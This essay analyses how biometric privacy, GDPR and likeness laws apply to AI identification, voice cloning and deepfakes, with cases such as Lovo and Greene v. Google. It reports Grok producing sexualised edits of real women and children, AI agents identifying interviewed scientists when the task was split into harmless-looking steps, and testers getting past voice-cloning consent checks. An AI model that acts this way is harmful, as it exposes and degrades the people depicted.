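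Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act is written specifically for profiling and bans certain systems that sort people by their biometric data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when five conditions hold: someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system; it is a biometric categorisation system; it sorts individual people; it does so from their biometric data; and it infers their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

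Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers, for example, a system that analyses social media photographs to guess people's politics and then sends them targeted messages. It also covers a system whose maker claims it can infer religion from tattoos or faces, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its product doesn't work.

Each condition narrows this ban. It does not cover systems that guess age, income or health from a face, because those traits are not on its list. It also does not cover software that sorts people by eye colour, or that estimates the mix of ages and ethnic groups in a crowd without sorting individuals. Developers may label lawfully obtained face datasets by ethnicity to check for bias. The ban excludes features that are a necessary part of another service, such as a shop's virtual try-on filter.

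The ban's biggest omission is text. The AI Act's separate ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools has the same gap. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists inferring emotions from written text among the practices that rule does not cover, because writing is not biometric data. The rule therefore stops an employer from inferring emotions from workers' faces but not from their e-mails.

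A general chat model does not fit the wording neatly, even when the input is a face. If a user uploads a stranger's portrait and asks whether the person is gay, the model may guess, but its developer did not design it as a biometric categorisation system. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that a system's objective and design are central to the ban. The ban would apply much more easily to a marketing company that ran thousands of portraits through the same model to sort customers.

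### Limits at collection, at use and by purpose

BIPA limits the collection of biometric data, and the best reason to set the limit there is that later misuse is hard to detect. People on a train usually won't find out that a stranger asked a chatbot to identify them, but a company that collects face scans leaves evidence in files and contracts, and its engineers can testify. Limiting collection also protects people if the company is later sold or its model leaks.

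Biometric privacy enforcement is poorly suited to limiting abilities that do not depend on any particular person's data. Lermen and colleagues used summarising, searching and comparing, which millions of people need for ordinary work. Removing one person's posts from the training data would not stop an agent from reading those posts on the live web. An equivalent of BIPA for text would require a company to get a written release before reading a public comment, which would outlaw search engines along with the profilers.

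The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* shifted CUBI, the state's biometric privacy law, towards limiting how data is used. It added an AI exemption that lets a developer test a model for racial bias on face measurements without first getting consent, but the exemption ends when somebody uses a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

The Texas rule also gives developers a reason to make their models refuse to name people, because refusing is evidence of what the system is for. Under BIPA's capability test, refusing does not change whether the data could be used to identify someone.

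The statute does not specify whose use determines whether the exemption applies. Under a literal reading, a developer could lose the exemption as soon as one customer used its chat model to identify a stranger. A court would more likely look at what the developer built and marketed the system to do, but no court seems to have decided the question. FBT Gibbons' *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers* warns companies that CUBI still governs them unless their use falls under the security exemption or is unrelated to identifying specific people.

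That security exemption covers AI systems for preventing, detecting or investigating fraud, harassment, security incidents "or any other illegal activity", and it has no exception for identification. A shop could apparently run face recognition on every customer to look for known thieves. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) defends the change because the lawsuits against Google and Meta had left buyers unsure what they could install. One county had asked the attorney general whether a vendor could supply certain security features to a school district. The uncertainty was real, but the exemption resolves it by dropping the consent rule for some of the uses people most object to.

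Under the same act, Texas government bodies may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data without consent if gathering the data would infringe that person's legal rights. This may limit police use less than it first appears to, because the act's definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos, recordings and anything generated from them, which seems to leave out the usual material for face recognition. The rule also covers gathering images from the internet, but again only if the gathering would infringe somebody's rights.

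The AI Act's third approach is to ban a purpose. A ban doesn't depend on people reading consent forms, and it suits practices that hardly anyone would defend, such as sorting strangers by presumed sexual orientation. It is also easy to obey, because few legitimate businesses need to do these things. But legislators have to describe the forbidden purpose in advance, and the Future of Privacy Forum raises the possibility that a system could produce a similar result without explicitly inferring a listed trait. For example, an advertiser could sort faces into unnamed groups that happen to correlate with religion.

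A limit on use seems the best of the three for naming and linking people, because the underlying abilities are too general to remove. But it will be hard to enforce against individual users. In earlier work, Li got AI agents to identify six of the interviewed scientists by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks, and Lermen and colleagues did not even need to split it up.

### Whether the GDPR fills the gap

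The GDPR covers much of what the biometric rules leave out, because it applies to any information about an identifiable person, whatever its source. A guess about someone's income is personal data if it relates to a known individual, and so is a link between a pseudonym and a name. A company needs a legal ground to produce either one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a practice the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

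The GDPR gives stronger protection to inferences about sensitive traits. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that data processing that reveals sensitive information counts as processing sensitive data, whether or not the information is correct. An advertiser that infers customers' religion from their posts therefore needs their explicit consent or another exception in Article 9, even if it uses no facial data. Article 9 also covers health, which the AI Act's ban on biometric sorting omits.

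The GDPR's rules on accuracy help less. They require companies to keep personal data accurate and let people have errors corrected. In 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the information but not correct it. A person whom a model has mistaken for someone else has the same right, and the developer would have the same trouble making the correction.

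A right to accuracy does not help someone the model has described correctly. The Reddit users in Staab's study would have had little to correct, since most of the guesses about them were right. Someone who wants to correct a wrong guess about their income has to tell the company that made it their real income.

Objecting to the processing is more useful, but people can only object if they know about it. A model often makes an inference in answer to a single question and keeps no file on the person, so a request for a copy of one's data may turn up nothing. If someone uses a chatbot to find out who runs an anonymous account, the GDPR may not cover that user, because it exempts purely personal and household activity. The exemption probably ends if the user publishes the name, but until then only the company that operates the chatbot has duties under the GDPR.

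## Models that imitate a person's face or voice

A model can name a stranger only if it has learned about that person or can look them up, but it can usually imitate someone from a short recording or photograph that the user supplies. Rules about training data do little to prevent this, because the model can copy people its developer has never heard of. An older branch of law, known in the United States as the right of publicity, fits the problem better. It protects people against commercial use of their name, picture or voice without permission. Unlike biometric law, which depends on what a company collects, it depends on what the public sees or hears.

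### How three seconds of speech become a new voice

Microsoft's VALL-E, a speech model published in January 2023, can imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. A user with three seconds of Ana talking could generate audio of her voice reading a sentence she has never spoken.

Software first turns the recording into codes. It cuts the sound into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. Three seconds of sound become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes, which take up about as much space as a page of text. The user also supplies a transcript of the recording and the sentence Ana's imitated voice should read. From both texts and the 1,800 codes, the model predicts which codes should come next. Software then turns the predicted codes back into sound.

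The result sounds like Ana because the model, like Voicebox, learned in training to continue a clip in the same voice. Imitating her does not change the model's weights, so it stores nothing new about her. Leaving her recordings out of the training set would hardly have weakened the imitation, as Kim and colleagues found with Voicebox.

Some voice-imitation systems use a speaker encoder, whose embeddings could well count as voiceprints under BIPA. VALL-E instead uses codes that are closer to a compressed recording. A court would treat those codes as voiceprints only if it read BIPA broadly, as in *Delgado*.

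A three-second recording captures the pitch and timbre of a voice much better than it captures the speaker's habits, such as where they pause. To copy those habits, services ask for half an hour or more of speech and train the model further on it, which changes the model's weights.

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The man who made the audio said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, so the penalty did not depend on any right Biden had in his voice.

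### How photographs become a face

Most image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. A description can't specify a private person's face, so the user has to add pictures. With DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, the user trains the generator a little further on three to five photographs of one person until a made-up word in the description stands for that person. The changes to the weights can fit in a small file that people swap online. Like a face template, such a file concerns one known person, and its holder can delete it.

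InstantID (2024) can imitate a face from one photograph without extra training. A face recognition network computes an embedding from the photograph, which guides the image generator alongside the text prompt. Five landmarks show the generator where to put the eyes, nose and mouth. Face search engines use the same kind of embedding, so a company that offered this method to the public would struggle to argue that it had made no face scan. Newer general models take in the reference photograph directly, with no separate step for faces, and how BIPA applies to them is as uncertain as it is for other image editors.

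Video is harder because the face has to stay the same while the head turns. The face-swapping software that became popular in 2017 trained one network to compress pictures of two people's faces and a separate network for each person to rebuild them. Because the first network was trained on both faces, it learned to describe expressions and head positions in a form that either rebuilding network could use. If a user compressed a frame of Ben smiling and rebuilt it with Ana's network, the result was Ana smiling. Training took hundreds of pictures of each person. Current video models can start from a single picture and keep the face consistent by working on many frames together.

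Training data matter more for famous people, because a generator may be able to draw them from their names alone. Leaving their pictures out of the data would probably remove that ability, but any user could still produce a likeness by uploading a portrait.

### The singer who sounded like Bette Midler

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which applies Midler's case to AI, notes that the advertisers had a licence for the song. Midler had no copyright claim, because copyright allows a performer to imitate another's recording, however closely.

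In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bette Midler. It called a voice "more personal than any work of authorship" and held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

That rule protects few people, since most voices are not widely known. It also comes from court decisions rather than California's publicity statute. The statute did not help Midler because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the commercial used the backing singer's. The same gap in the statute could matter in a suit against an AI company that says it hired an actor.

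### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 a client on the freelance site Fiverr paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio ads. In 2020 a different Fiverr client paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that the client said were for academic research only. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, had been offering his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers wrote to Lovo, it acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings.

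Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, ruled in July 2025 on Lovo's motion to dismiss their suit.

| Claim | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Selling and advertising with the cloned voices | Survived |
| Consumer protection | Telling subscribers that they had full commercial rights to the voices | Survived |
| Contract | Using the recordings for purposes Lovo had ruled out | Survived |
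| Copyright in one of Sage's recordings | Playing part of the real recording to investors | Survived |
| Copyright, training | Training the model on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright, cloned voices | New speech that imitated the recordings | Dismissed |
| Trademark and false advertising | Confusion about the actors' connection with Lovo | Dismissed |

The first claim matters most for other people because it is about the output and doesn't require a contract. New York law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. Lovo argued that the statute did not cover digital copies of the living, because the legislature had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of the dead. Judge Oetken replied that the legislature had no need to mention the living, because New York's highest court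 had already accepted, in Lindsay Lohan's suit over a video game character, that a computer-generated image can be a portrait. He added that a "voice clone capable of saying anything, forever" could do more harm than older kinds of copying.

The actors had little trouble showing that people would recognise them. They filed statements from colleagues, and Lovo's own advertising had called its copies "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. The law's one-year time limit was a bigger threat to their case, since it normally runs from first publication and Lovo had published some of the material years before. But the software kept producing new clips in the same voices, and the judge thought each one might restart the one-year period.

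The training claim failed because the actors never explained, even in general terms, what training is. Judge Oetken thought they could probably fix this, and they submitted a new version. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo asked him to reject it. He does not seem to have ruled yet.

Training did play a part in the contract claim. The judge found it plausible that making a commercial model fell outside the uses Lovo had promised the two plaintiffs, "academic" research and test scripts for radio. But a narrator whose audiobooks a developer has scraped from the web has no such promise to enforce. Without a recognisable copy of her voice, she could rely only on copyright, if she owns any, or biometric law.

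### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. David Greene, who hosted National Public Radio's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google in a California court in January 2026, alleging that the male host imitates his voice. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

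As evidence that the host sounds like him, Greene's complaint cites an unnamed forensic company that compared his broadcasts with the host's voice. The company gave a score of 53 to 60 on a scale from −100 to 100, and it regards anything above 50 as relatively strong evidence of the same speaker. Other NPR presenters showed little or no similarity. Greene also filed paired clips of himself and the host, and quoted a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who thought one of the voices "sounded eerily like" him.

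The forensic score is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is only slightly above the company's own threshold and the scale is proprietary. If one American man in 10,000 had a voice that scored above 50 against the host, that would be about 13,000 men, and Greene is one of the few whom journalists would recognise. The comparison with other presenters shows that the host doesn't sound like everyone at NPR, but it does not rule out a coincidence. The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice, which a similarity score cannot establish.

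The Poynter remark seems to be better evidence for this kind of claim, because the writer was reviewing a product, not listening for Greene. Another reviewer whom Greene quotes heard only the flow of a "typical NPR explainer", a style that isn't particular to any one person. A blind test in which regular listeners tried to name the host would be stronger evidence than any of this.

If Google did hire an actor, Greene is in much the same position as Midler, and his claim may be weaker under the California statute than under the judge-made rule. He would then need to show that Google imitated him on purpose. The best evidence would be Google's records of how it chose the actor, what it told him, and whether anyone mentioned Greene.

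Google first moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's real complaint was that Google had copied his broadcasts, which would make this a copyright case. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July 2026. He wrote that the claims "are fundamentally about the program's outputs" and that a voice, unlike a particular performance, is not fixed in any recording. He saw no reason to treat imitation by a machine differently from imitation by a person.

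Both sides in the BIPA suits over voice training can use that ruling. Plaintiffs can quote the part about voices when a company argues that copyright law displaces their claims. The companies can answer that Judge Breyer relied on the difference between outputs and inputs, and that claims over training concern inputs.

In October the state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint has no legal basis even if its facts are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The suit can go ahead, but nobody has yet ruled on whether the AI host sounds like Greene.

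### What the newer statutes add

Legislators have been extending likeness law to cover AI directly. The main examples differ in whom they protect and in how far they reach beyond the person who publishes the fake.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What it forbids | Tool makers and platforms | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | The person or heirs; record companies for their exclusive artists | Commercial use of a name, picture or voice, real or simulated, without consent; knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness | Liable for a tool whose primary purpose is unauthorised copies | News, criticism, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
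| Illinois's digital-replica amendment, in force since January 2025 | The person, heirs or licence holders | Knowingly publishing a recording or video that contains an unauthorised replica | Liable for helping once they actually know | News, commentary, satire and parody, with limits |
| Denmark's likeness law, as the government proposed it in 2025 | The person imitated | Publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's face, voice or other features without consent | Platforms must remove them after notice | Satire, parody and social criticism |
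| US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025 | Federal prosecutors; the FTC against platforms | Knowingly publishing intimate images, real or realistically faked, without consent | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Matters of public concern; some medical and legal uses |
| NO FAKES Act, pending (2025 text) | The person, heirs or licence holders | Publishing unauthorised replicas of a voice or likeness | Liable for tools designed mainly for this; platforms must remove replicas after notice | News, documentary, criticism, satire and parody |

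Danish ministers had planned for their law to take effect on 31 March 2026. Most unusually, it protects everybody, even when the imitation isn't used commercially. Tennessee's act also covers ordinary residents, but it grew out of the music industry's worries and lets record companies sue.

Rules based on a tool's primary purpose will miss most of the companies that matter. If a voice service makes 10 million clones and 2% are unauthorised, it has made 200,000 clones without consent, but its primary purpose is still lawful because 98% of its work is lawful. Such a rule would apply to an app sold for faking celebrities' voices, but probably not to a general chatbot. Illinois's test of actual knowledge applies to more companies, although a company can stay ignorant until somebody complains.

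Duties to remove fakes don't have this weakness, but they encourage platforms to delete too much. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, while those that leave an unlawful one up can face FTC enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, similarly objected that the 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act gives platforms little reason to check whether a video is parody.

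The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor in a dispute with its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, over how to regulate AI (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

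The bill would make voice and likeness a form of federal intellectual property that people can license. In the Lovo case, Judge Oetken gave one reason for caution when he refused to treat the actors' voices as trademarks. People can transfer trademark rights in their own identity. Jacques Cousteau assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. A young singer who signs away her digital voice could end up worse off than one with no such right to sell. The 2025 text of the bill tried to limit this risk by capping the length of licences.

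### Grok's pictures of undressed women

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and of some children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Regulators acted much faster than in any of the biometric cases. Within weeks Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations under their laws on online platforms. The British and Irish data protection authorities then opened inquiries, and French prosecutors searched X's office in Paris. The company first limited the feature on X to paying users,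 then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

These authorities relied mainly on platform, consumer, criminal and general data protection law. An Illinois woman in one of the pictures could recover $1,000 or $5,000 under BIPA if the editing involved a scan of her face, as the suit over Grok's face scans alleges. But BIPA would not get the picture taken down, and most of the people affected do not live in Illinois.

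The Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so the Act generally doesn't cover a humiliating picture of a real woman in a bikini. Platforms' duty to remove images within 48 hours began only on 19 May 2026, after the worst of the episode.

### Asking for permission first

Some companies try to limit imitation to people who have agreed to it. OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, asked people to record themselves reading out numbers and then choose who could put them in videos. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past this check within a day by impersonating well-known people.

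Voice-cloning services often ask for little proof that a user has the right to copy a voice. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six of them. Four, including Lovo and ElevenLabs, let testers clone a voice from public audio after little more than ticking a box to say they had the right to do so. The other two had extra safeguards, but the testers got around one service's by playing a recording through a computer's speakers.

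In a stronger check, the person reads out a random sentence and the service compares that recording with the sample. This stops someone who has only an old interview, unless he clones the voice on a service without such a check and has the clone read the sentence. Determined fraudsters will therefore look for the weakest service, or download a model and run it themselves. A check still stops the casual user who wants to make a colleague say something stupid, which is probably a much more common kind of abuse.

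To compare the two recordings, the company has to compute a voiceprint for each. An honest customer can sign a release on the screen, but if the customer is lying and the sample is Ana's, the company has computed her voiceprint without her consent while trying to protect her. YouTube has a similar problem with the tool it opened to video creators in October 2025, which takes a selfie video and an identity document and searches new uploads for the creator's face. The search has to examine everyone else's face too. Under *Zellmer*, YouTube's best defence would be that it cannot identify those other people, because it holds no templates for them.

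### A voice used in training but never copied

Suppose a developer trains a speech model on broadcasts by Carol Marin and thousands of other people, then sells a synthetic newsreader that sounds like nobody in particular. Marin could not use the rule in *Midler* or the New York and Tennessee laws, because they all require a recognisable voice. Illinois's replica law would also not apply, because it requires that a reasonable person would believe the voice was hers. BIPA doesn't depend on what the product sounds like, so she has a claim if she can prove that the developer computed her voiceprint without a release and can connect that conduct with Illinois.

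It is less clear how much Marin has lost. The synthetic newsreader would compete with her even if the developer had left her broadcasts out. Whether anyone could misuse her voiceprint depends on what the developer kept. A table linking each speaker's name to a voiceprint is a real risk to her if it leaks. If the developer deleted each voiceprint after use and the model can't produce her voice from her name, the law mainly protects her right to refuse.

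Biometric law may be more useful when a user clones a private person's face or voice. If a scammer uploads a few seconds of Ana's voice and calls her parents in the cloned voice, he hasn't advertised anything or published a recording, so likeness law fits badly. He has committed fraud, but the police may never find him. The cloning service is easier to find, and if it computed an embedding of Ana's voice without her release, it may owe her damages under BIPA even though it never knew who she was.
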